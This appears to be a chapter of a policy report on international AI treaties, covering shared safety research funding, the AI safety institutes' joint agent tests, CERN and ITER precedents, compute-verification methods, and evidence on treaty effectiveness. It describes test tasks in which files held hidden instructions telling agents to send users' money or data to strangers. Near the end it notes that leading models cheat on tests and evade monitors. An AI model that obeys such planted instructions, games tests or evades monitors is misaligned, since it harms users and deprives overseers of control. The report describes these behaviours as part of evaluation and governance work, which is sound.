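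These examples differ in what the recipient can do with the result. The recipient learns about a training run from proof of how much compute it used, but can apply an elicitation technique to its own models. Governments could judge each project this way, since the research field is a poor guide. Software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, is fairly safe to share even though it belongs to the riskier field of evaluation, but a set of difficult hacking tasks is not, because a developer could train on it. Canada's AI safety institute makes a similar distinction, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold data on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as insights into jailbreaks.

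A state that is ahead may even choose to give away safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

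### The network of AI safety institutes

Some governments already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's appointment as coordinator. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, members discussed the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, elicit a model's abilities and keep results comparable.

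China is not a member. The World Internet Conference's report calls for coordinated evaluations with comparable results, so some Chinese experts are interested. But the United States and China, the two main developer states, have no joint technical body. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes their incident channel as, for now, an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

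The network has published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025, members tested models in conversations in languages including Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gives the February results.

The institutes tested AI agents in July 2025, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Britain led a part on hacking, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For the part Singapore led, the institutes translated 156 English tasks into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless job led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third group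 was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as sending a message when several contacts had the same name. The agents used simulated tools, so their mistakes had no real effects.

The larger of the two models passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed 23%. The agents were less dangerous than these scores suggest, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to complete it. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so a small difference between two languages means little.

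The results on grading are more useful for a treaty. Two other AI models and people judged the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A shared standard that allowed AI judges would therefore have to specify how often people must check them, and in which languages.

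Taking part in such a test does not give a government the means to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading a test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but the published records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three.

The United States did not take part in the third test, and Adan and colleagues found no later test by the network. Singapore and South Korea have also jointly tested whether agents leak data during routine work, according to Singapore AISI's web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Participation is voluntary, so members can skip any exercise. CAISI said in February 2026 that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and it can decline to join exercises that it thinks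 do not serve those interests.

### What a state could owe

A treaty could require states to contribute to shared safety research, which is now voluntary. Money would be the simplest contribution, as it would be for the UN panel, and the fund could spend it where it is most needed.

Computing time would help researchers who cannot afford enough chips. The treaty should fix the amount of computing and not its price, since prices change. If a party lent 1,000 chips for a year, and each averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, researchers would get

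1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would be worth about $17.5 million.

States could also lend staff. Judging by the joint tests, this works best when visiting staff have real responsibility. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish. If a few American and Chinese engineers worked on the same verification project, the two governments would also gain technical contacts they now lack.

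Access to models would be the hardest contribution to get, because private companies own them and fear that the weights will be stolen. But researchers who can study only older or weaker models may miss the problems that matter most. Bengio and colleagues describe a secure arrangement in which testers cannot see a model's weights and the developer cannot see which tests they run. They consider it technically possible, though engineers would still have to build efficient versions.

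The most ambitious contribution would be a joint laboratory with its own staff and chips. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a shared cluster could also be used to test methods of verifying computing. Someone could misuse its chips to build dangerous systems, but the partners would be more likely to notice this on a machine they all used.

### CERN and ITER

Under its 1953 convention, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, divides its costs among its members according to their average net national income over three years. The members can vote to cap any one state's share. Germany pays about a fifth of the costs. Members pay mostly in cash, which lets CERN's managers buy what the laboratory needs.

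The convention also bars CERN from work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. An AI laboratory could adopt the first rule, but it would need exceptions to the second. If its researchers found a way around the safeguards of every leading model, for instance, they would have to warn developers before publishing.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, follows a different plan. Its partners are the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the two main states developing AI, China and the United States. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and each of the others about 9%. The partners contribute mostly finished parts, so governments can spend the money at home and their companies gain experience in fusion technology.

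The drawback of this arrangement is that the parts have to fit together. Sections of ITER's reactor vessel arrived with edges too irregular to weld as planned, and workers had to repair them. Cracked cooling pipes and the pandemic caused further delays. The partners first hoped to start the reactor in 2016, later planned for 2025, and now expect research to begin in 2034. Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies are on track to overtake ITER. A nine-year delay would be far worse in a field that moves as fast as AI.

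AI safety projects depend less on one another than the parts of a reactor do, so contributions in kind should cause fewer problems. One country could study training data while another worked on monitoring. But the institutes' joint test still had a small version of ITER's problem. Seah and colleagues report that some tools failed because a name was translated in a task but not in the software tool the task relied on. States should therefore pay cash for anything several of them must build together, and contribute in kind to projects that can succeed or fail independently.

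### Splitting a billion dollars

Suppose all states together pay $1 billion a year into a research fund. The United States has about 26% of the world's national income and China about 17%. Epoch AI estimates their shares of AI computing at about 72% and 10%.

| Payer | By national income | By AI computing | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $260 million | $720 million | $490 million |
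| China | $170 million | $100 million | $135 million |
| All other states | $570 million | $180 million | $375 million |

The United States would prefer to divide the cost by income, which would save it $460 million a year. China would prefer to divide it by computing, and so would most other states, which could argue that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. If only the United States and China took part, China would pay about $395 million by income and $122 million by computing.

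Shipping provides a precedent for the second method. Contributions to the International Maritime Organization depend mainly on the size of each state's merchant fleet, so Liberia and Panama are among the largest payers. The International Civil Aviation Organization bases contributions on both a state's ability to pay and its importance in aviation, much like the last column of the table.

Governments already publish their national income, but they would have to agree on how to count computing before basing contributions on it. If they counted chips by location, the United States would pay for chips on its territory that Chinese companies rent. If they counted by user, China would pay for those chips, but someone would have to trace the customers. A state could also lower its bill by hiding chips, though it would gain little. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100,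 each would add $50 a year to a state's bill, while a chip costs about $30,000 to buy.

The sums are small for either government. Bengio and colleagues write that AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the output of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which means roughly $500 billion or more. The whole fund would be at most about 0.2% of that. An American government would probably object less to the amount than to paying 72% of the cost of research that China could use. It might demand a matching share of the votes, and it would find the average of the two methods easier to accept.

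### Old money under a new name

A government could meet its duty without paying for any new research. If the United States already spent $300 million a year on AI safety and owed $260 million, it could relabel part of its existing budget. This happened with climate finance. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020, and the OECD counted $83.3 billion for that year. Oxfam put the real value at no more than $24.5 billion, mainly because many countries had counted loans at full value and included projects that were only partly about the climate.

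Payments into a common fund are harder to relabel than spending on research at home. For domestic research, the treaty could count only spending above a state's average for the three years before it joined, and require a public list of projects. The parties would need to agree on prices for contributions in kind in advance, as they do at ITER, so that a state cannot claim $50 million for computing time worth $17.5 million. The treaty would also have to set a minimum for domestic spending, because otherwise a government could pay its share and then cut its own AI safety institute's budget by the same amount.

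### When safety research makes AI more capable

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. This makes models more likely to refuse harmful requests, but also better at following instructions and so more useful as products. Bengio and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that does not make AI safer on balance. Methods for supervising very capable AI, for instance, could encourage developers to build systems that people can no longer monitor themselves.

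A fund could reject projects whose results a rival could use directly to improve its models. It could still support work in areas such as verification methods, incident reporting and faster software repair. But it would turn away much of the work on alignment, which many researchers consider the most important unsolved problem. States would have to pay for that work at home and decide later which finished methods to give away, as the United States did with the locks on its nuclear weapons.

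More research would also not address dangers that developers already know how to prevent. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that companies lacked strong enough incentives to use them. A state's payments into a research fund should therefore never count towards its duty to make its own developers test and secure their models.

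## How the commitments compare on verification, cost and compliance

Other parties can easily check whether a state has paid its share of a research fund. Checking whether the state's companies had stayed below a limit on training would be much harder, because most of the evidence would be inside data centers. The seven kinds of commitment also differ in who pays for them and in what a state could gain by cheating.

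| Commitment | What the state promises | What outsiders can observe | Who bears the cost | What a cheat gains | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | To make developers test and secure their models | Laws, regulators' staff and published reports, but not how hard the testers tried | Developers, and taxpayers who fund the testers | Earlier releases | Duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining |
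| Standards | To put an agreed specification into national rules | The text of the rules, and how the regulator does in an audit | Regulators and developers | Lower costs for its companies | Audits of aviation regulators |
| Warning | To report dangerous incidents | Whether someone answers the line, and damage that crosses the border | The government, which pays little | Secrecy and less embarrassment | The 1986 nuclear accident convention |
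| Non-proliferation | To keep chips, weights or dangerous models from spreading | Legal exports and public releases, but not thefts or private transfers | Chip makers, open-weight developers and the countries refused | Sales and influence | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Limits | To allow no AI development beyond a line | Large data centers, but not what their chips compute | Leading developers and their customers | Possibly a decisive lead | Naval and nuclear arms treaties |
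| Scientific assessment | To fund, staff and answer a joint body | Payments, nominations and replies, but not withheld data | Taxpayers, and developers who share results | Secrecy about its models | The climate panel |
| Research | To contribute money, staff or computing | Payments and computing time, but not always whether the spending is new | Taxpayers | Research that others paid for | CERN and ITER |

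Weak checks are tolerable when a state would gain little by breaking a commitment. A government that underpays a research fund saves a few hundred million dollars at most. A state that secretly broke a training limit while its rival kept to it could gain a lead in the most powerful technology of the time, so training limits need much better checks than the other commitments.

Taxpayers would fund research, scientific assessment and an incident office, at a cost that is small for a large state. Testing would delay developers and their customers, and limits would deprive them of models that would otherwise be built. The lost value of those models would probably far exceed the cost of the inspectors. Costs that fall on a few companies also meet organised opposition, as New York's clause on audits did before negotiators dropped it.

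*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates several kinds of agreement by whether the parties could verify them. By its ratings, states can already verify joint projects in which they pool money or chips, as well as transfers of chips or of knowledge about risks if the giver can tolerate some misuse. It rates rules on what data centers compute as unverifiable today, but says they could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. A system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies might also become verifiable in that time, while verification of rules on AI weapons would still be limited. The ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

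### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem of checking a rule on large-scale AI into four parts. Companies would first declare, in confidence, which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm that:

1. the developer really did the training or other work it declared;
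2. that work follows the rules, for example because the model passed the required tests;
3. the declared data centers did no other large-scale work;
4. nobody in the country has a large undeclared cluster.

A state that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to get caught, so verification is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting a false declaration but only a 40% chance of detecting an undeclared data center, their chance of catching a determined cheat would be about 40%.

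"Large-scale" here means thousands of advanced chips working for several months. That covers frontier training and mass use of a model, but most of the methods would not detect a small group running a stolen or downloaded model on a few machines.

### The means of verification and how ready they are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale from usable now to speculative. The table combines those ratings with the judgements in the two 2025 studies.

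| Means | What it would show | Readiness | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each advanced chip and where it is | Needs engineering but no new science | Chips sold before the register began |
| Data-center inspections | That the declared chips are there and nobody has altered them | Usable now | What the chips do between visits |
| Records of training runs | That a developer trained a model as declared | Needs research | Work that nobody declared |
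| Chips that report their own use | How much computing each chip has done | Needs research, then years to spread | Older chips |
| Devices outside the chip | Whether data traffic and power use fit the declared work | Early pilots | Small-scale use |
| Intelligence | Signs of hidden sites or false statements | In use | Hard to know, and hard for third parties to confirm |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees have seen | Usable with little preparation | Projects with few or very loyal staff |

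Under a chip register, officials would track each advanced chip from the factory until its owner scrapped it, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Fewer than two dozen plants made such chips in 2023, so officials could start counting at the factory. They could later confirm a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

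Inspections are the most readily available way to verify compliance, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience with them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's tools could guide a scheme for AI. However, an inspector cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them.

Records of training runs would help inspectors verify compliance. The developer would save copies of the unfinished model at intervals, record which data it used between them, and give the inspectors a hash, or short identifying code, of each copy. Inspectors could later repeat a few stretches of the run and see whether the results matched. To protect the developer's secrets, Harack and colleagues would do this in a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together. Neither side could read the other's data there,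 and only the verdict would leave. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work securely for a full frontier training run.

Chips could also count the operations they perform. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that these would take another four years to become common enough for a treaty to rely on. If the work began now, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

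Devices outside the chip could be ready much sooner. Harack and colleagues think that governments might design, build and install them after as little as several months of focused effort, partly because making the devices doesn't require the most advanced factories. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all the data that enters or leaves a data center. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into a chip to check what the chip is doing. The measurements come from a single Nvidia H200, while a cluster can contain thousands of chips. Power readings also need known error rates before anyone uses them to accuse a state, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would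 raise a false alarm.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two pilots in 2026. Amodo, a hardware company, is testing devices that intercept traffic on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test bed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's success, but Lucid's test bed provides the hostile testing that Baker and colleagues found most of the technology still lacked in 2025.

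Verification methods that rely on people need no new technology. A treaty could require each party to protect employees who confidentially report violations, and to let inspectors interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple and well tested in other fields, but of uncertain effectiveness. A government may protect an employee who reports that a company is deceiving it, but reporting is far more dangerous when the government itself is behind the deception.

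### The chips nobody can account for

Finding undeclared computing power is the hardest part of verification, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Seven of the eight proposals it compares include a chip register and seven include on-site inspectors, but the proposals offer less for finding undeclared computing power. Barten also co-wrote the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

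Epoch AI had traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large data centers covered the locations of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would still leave around a million chips without a known owner. That is twenty times the 50,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier training run, though the untraced chips are probably spread among many owners.

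Governments can usually find a very large data center from satellite images and electricity records, but smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. A low limit on training is therefore harder to verify than a high one. This assessment is based on public sources, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

### When a promise depends on what others do

Suppose states A and B have each promised to limit training. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

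| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states would rather keep the limit together than break it together. But if neither can see what the other is doing, A gains by breaking the limit whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its promise, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both break the limit and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

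Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough that the other state can drop the limit too before it falls behind. If B keeps its promise, A can expect cheating to be worth

4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q.

If q is above 1/3, this is less than the 3 that A gets by keeping the limit, so the 40% chance of detection in the earlier example would be enough to deter A from cheating. But if a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, A would cheat unless q was above 7/9, or about 78%. Even with good inspections, A keeps the limit only if it expects B to keep it too, because A still gets 0 from keeping it alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the same point about regulation in general, saying that governments may refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see that rivals are binding theirs.

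The values also depend on what governments believe. If both governments were convinced that the first superintelligence would destroy its makers along with everyone else, neither would gain from a secret lead, so neither would want to cheat. A shared scientific assessment, though not binding, could therefore make a limit easier to keep.

Some commitments are worth making even if no other state makes them. A state gains from protecting its model weights if the thefts this prevents would have cost it more than the protection, whatever its rival does. The same is true of repairing software, and of research that the state would use itself. It is partly true of testing, which protects people from their own country's models. But Baker and colleagues point out that a state that develops AI carefully can still suffer from another state's careless system, and may have weakened its own industry in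 the meantime. Cheap tests are worth requiring alone, but a long delay or a cap on training usually isn't.

States that control a supply can also act together without a rival's consent. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They did not need China's agreement because the pledge was about their own technology.

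### The evidence on whether treaties work

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a systematic review in *PNAS* of research on the effects of treaties. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured these effects, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

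The researchers found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but they found no significant effect on average in the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security). In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that some studies even linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, expecting few consequences if they ignore them.

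Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design choice that seemed to help. The researchers define enforcement as a set penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion, that a court, committee or other authority can impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by small groups also did better than those with hundreds of participants. Studies found larger effects around the time of signing than later.

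These findings apply only loosely to AI, because none of the evidence comes from treaties on frontier AI. Governments also choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons for joining. An average can also hide a success such as the Montreal Protocol. The findings on human rights treaties are disputed as well. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons uses statistics and case studies to conclude that ratifying these treaties improves practice on average, especially in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Citizens there can use the treaty against their own government.

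The contrast with trade is probably the most useful result, and *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains it by reciprocity. Each member of the World Trade Organization opens its market in return for access to others, so a member that loses that access has a reason to complain. A government that mistreats its own citizens takes nothing comparable from other governments. In disarmament, every party has an interest in every other party's compliance, which is why independent inspection matters so much.

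An AI agreement that gives states chips in return for following safety rules would resemble a trade treaty, since a supplier could stop shipments after a breach. A general duty to "manage risks", with periodic reports, would be more like a human rights treaty, and there is more reason to doubt that it would work. The finding on oversight suggests that inspections with no consequences attached will achieve little. Inspections can still be useful, because nobody can punish a breach they haven't discovered. The advantage of small groups is a reason to start with the United States and China. The stronger effects at signing could mean that a treaty's influence fades, which would be a problem for a training limit that has to hold for decades.

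### The general case against AI treaties

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. According to the paper, AI will determine which countries are rich and secure, and states break their promises when their security is threatened. On this view, a treaty would hold back the United States while authoritarian rivals caught up.

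This argument is strong against promises that nobody can check, but weaker when a state can see a violation in time and stop complying itself, as in the payoff example. Rivals have also made large arms cuts before. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had about 31,000 and 40,000 nuclear warheads at their peaks, and that the United States and Russia later reduced their strategic warheads to roughly 4,000 each. The end of the Cold War helped, but so did verification. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of checking missiles with making the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Since McBride and Thierer wrote, the United States and China have begun to discuss AI incidents, although neither has accepted a limit.

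Their second objection is that checking a model might require giving inspectors deep access to code and data that companies and governments have strong reasons to keep secret. Nuclear inspections faced the same difficulty, but an AI inspector could take the model itself, since it is only a file. A later article in Lawfare, which also published McBride and Thierer, replies that verification is possible but not trivial. The neutral data center is the most promising answer, but it doesn't exist yet, and Harack and colleagues concede that much about the cost and difficulty of large-scale verification is still unknown. For now, the objection holds against detailed rules on training but has little force against a chip register or a duty to warn, which reveal far less.

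Treaties are also slow. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* praises the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty but notes that the burdens of negotiation come early and the benefits late. Its protocol on illicit trade was adopted in 2012 but took effect only in 2018. Six years is far too long for a rule about particular AI models. Governments can move faster after a shock, as they did when they adopted the nuclear accident convention five months after Chernobyl, but only if usable methods are ready. The long wait for secure chips is therefore a reason to develop verification before states agree on a treaty.

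Finally, private companies build the models, and McBride and Thierer point out that some of these companies refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access. A government could also secretly approve a violation and then blame the company. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A host government would normally notice a large violation before foreign inspectors did, so if it failed to report one, the other parties could presume that it was involved.

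On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to Reuters. More than 1,200 people had signed the request by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked for the means to slow down if necessary, which is a much smaller request than a treaty requiring a slowdown.

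*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more speculative answer to cheating and loopholes. States would build their AI agents to obey instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty, so the agents would help enforce it. The proposal covers agents that states use and leaves private ones for later. Rivals would still have to verify that each other's agents worked this way, which is hard while leading models cheat on tests and sometimes evade their monitors.

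### What has to come first

A limit on training depends on nearly all the other commitments. The parties need a common way to count compute, a register of chips, and a way for inspectors to check what those chips do. Exporters must also keep large numbers of chips away from states outside the treaty. If governments agreed on the limit first, it would be several years before they could tell whether anyone was complying.

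Other commitments have fewer prerequisites. States cannot accept one another's test results until they share a standard for the tests. They have to secure model weights before they ban transferring them, because theft would defeat the ban. A duty to warn needs only a contact office and a national law that makes companies report incidents. Research into verification can start without any treaty, and it should start first because it takes the longest.

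Negotiators can also trade one commitment for another. The most obvious exchange is supplying chips in return for inspections, as in the Secure Chips Agreement. If China took part, it would gain computing power and the suppliers would gain information they now lack.

Another possible trade would pair a duty to warn about incidents, which would burden the United States more, with a delay in publishing dangerous open-weight models, which would burden China more. Neither government has much reason to accept its own half alone, but the two together would be roughly balanced.

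The parties can also accept a looser limit on training in return for more privacy. A high limit affects a few very large data centers, while a low one brings inspectors into many small ones. Harack and colleagues list the timing of checks as another choice. Inspectors could receive records six months late, when the secrets in them would be less valuable. Records that late would be acceptable for confirming that a company had tested a model, but useless for enforcing a training limit, which the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could break in about ten weeks.

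The US–China incident channel should stay separate from these bargains. If either government could suspend it during a dispute over chips, both might lose it when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.
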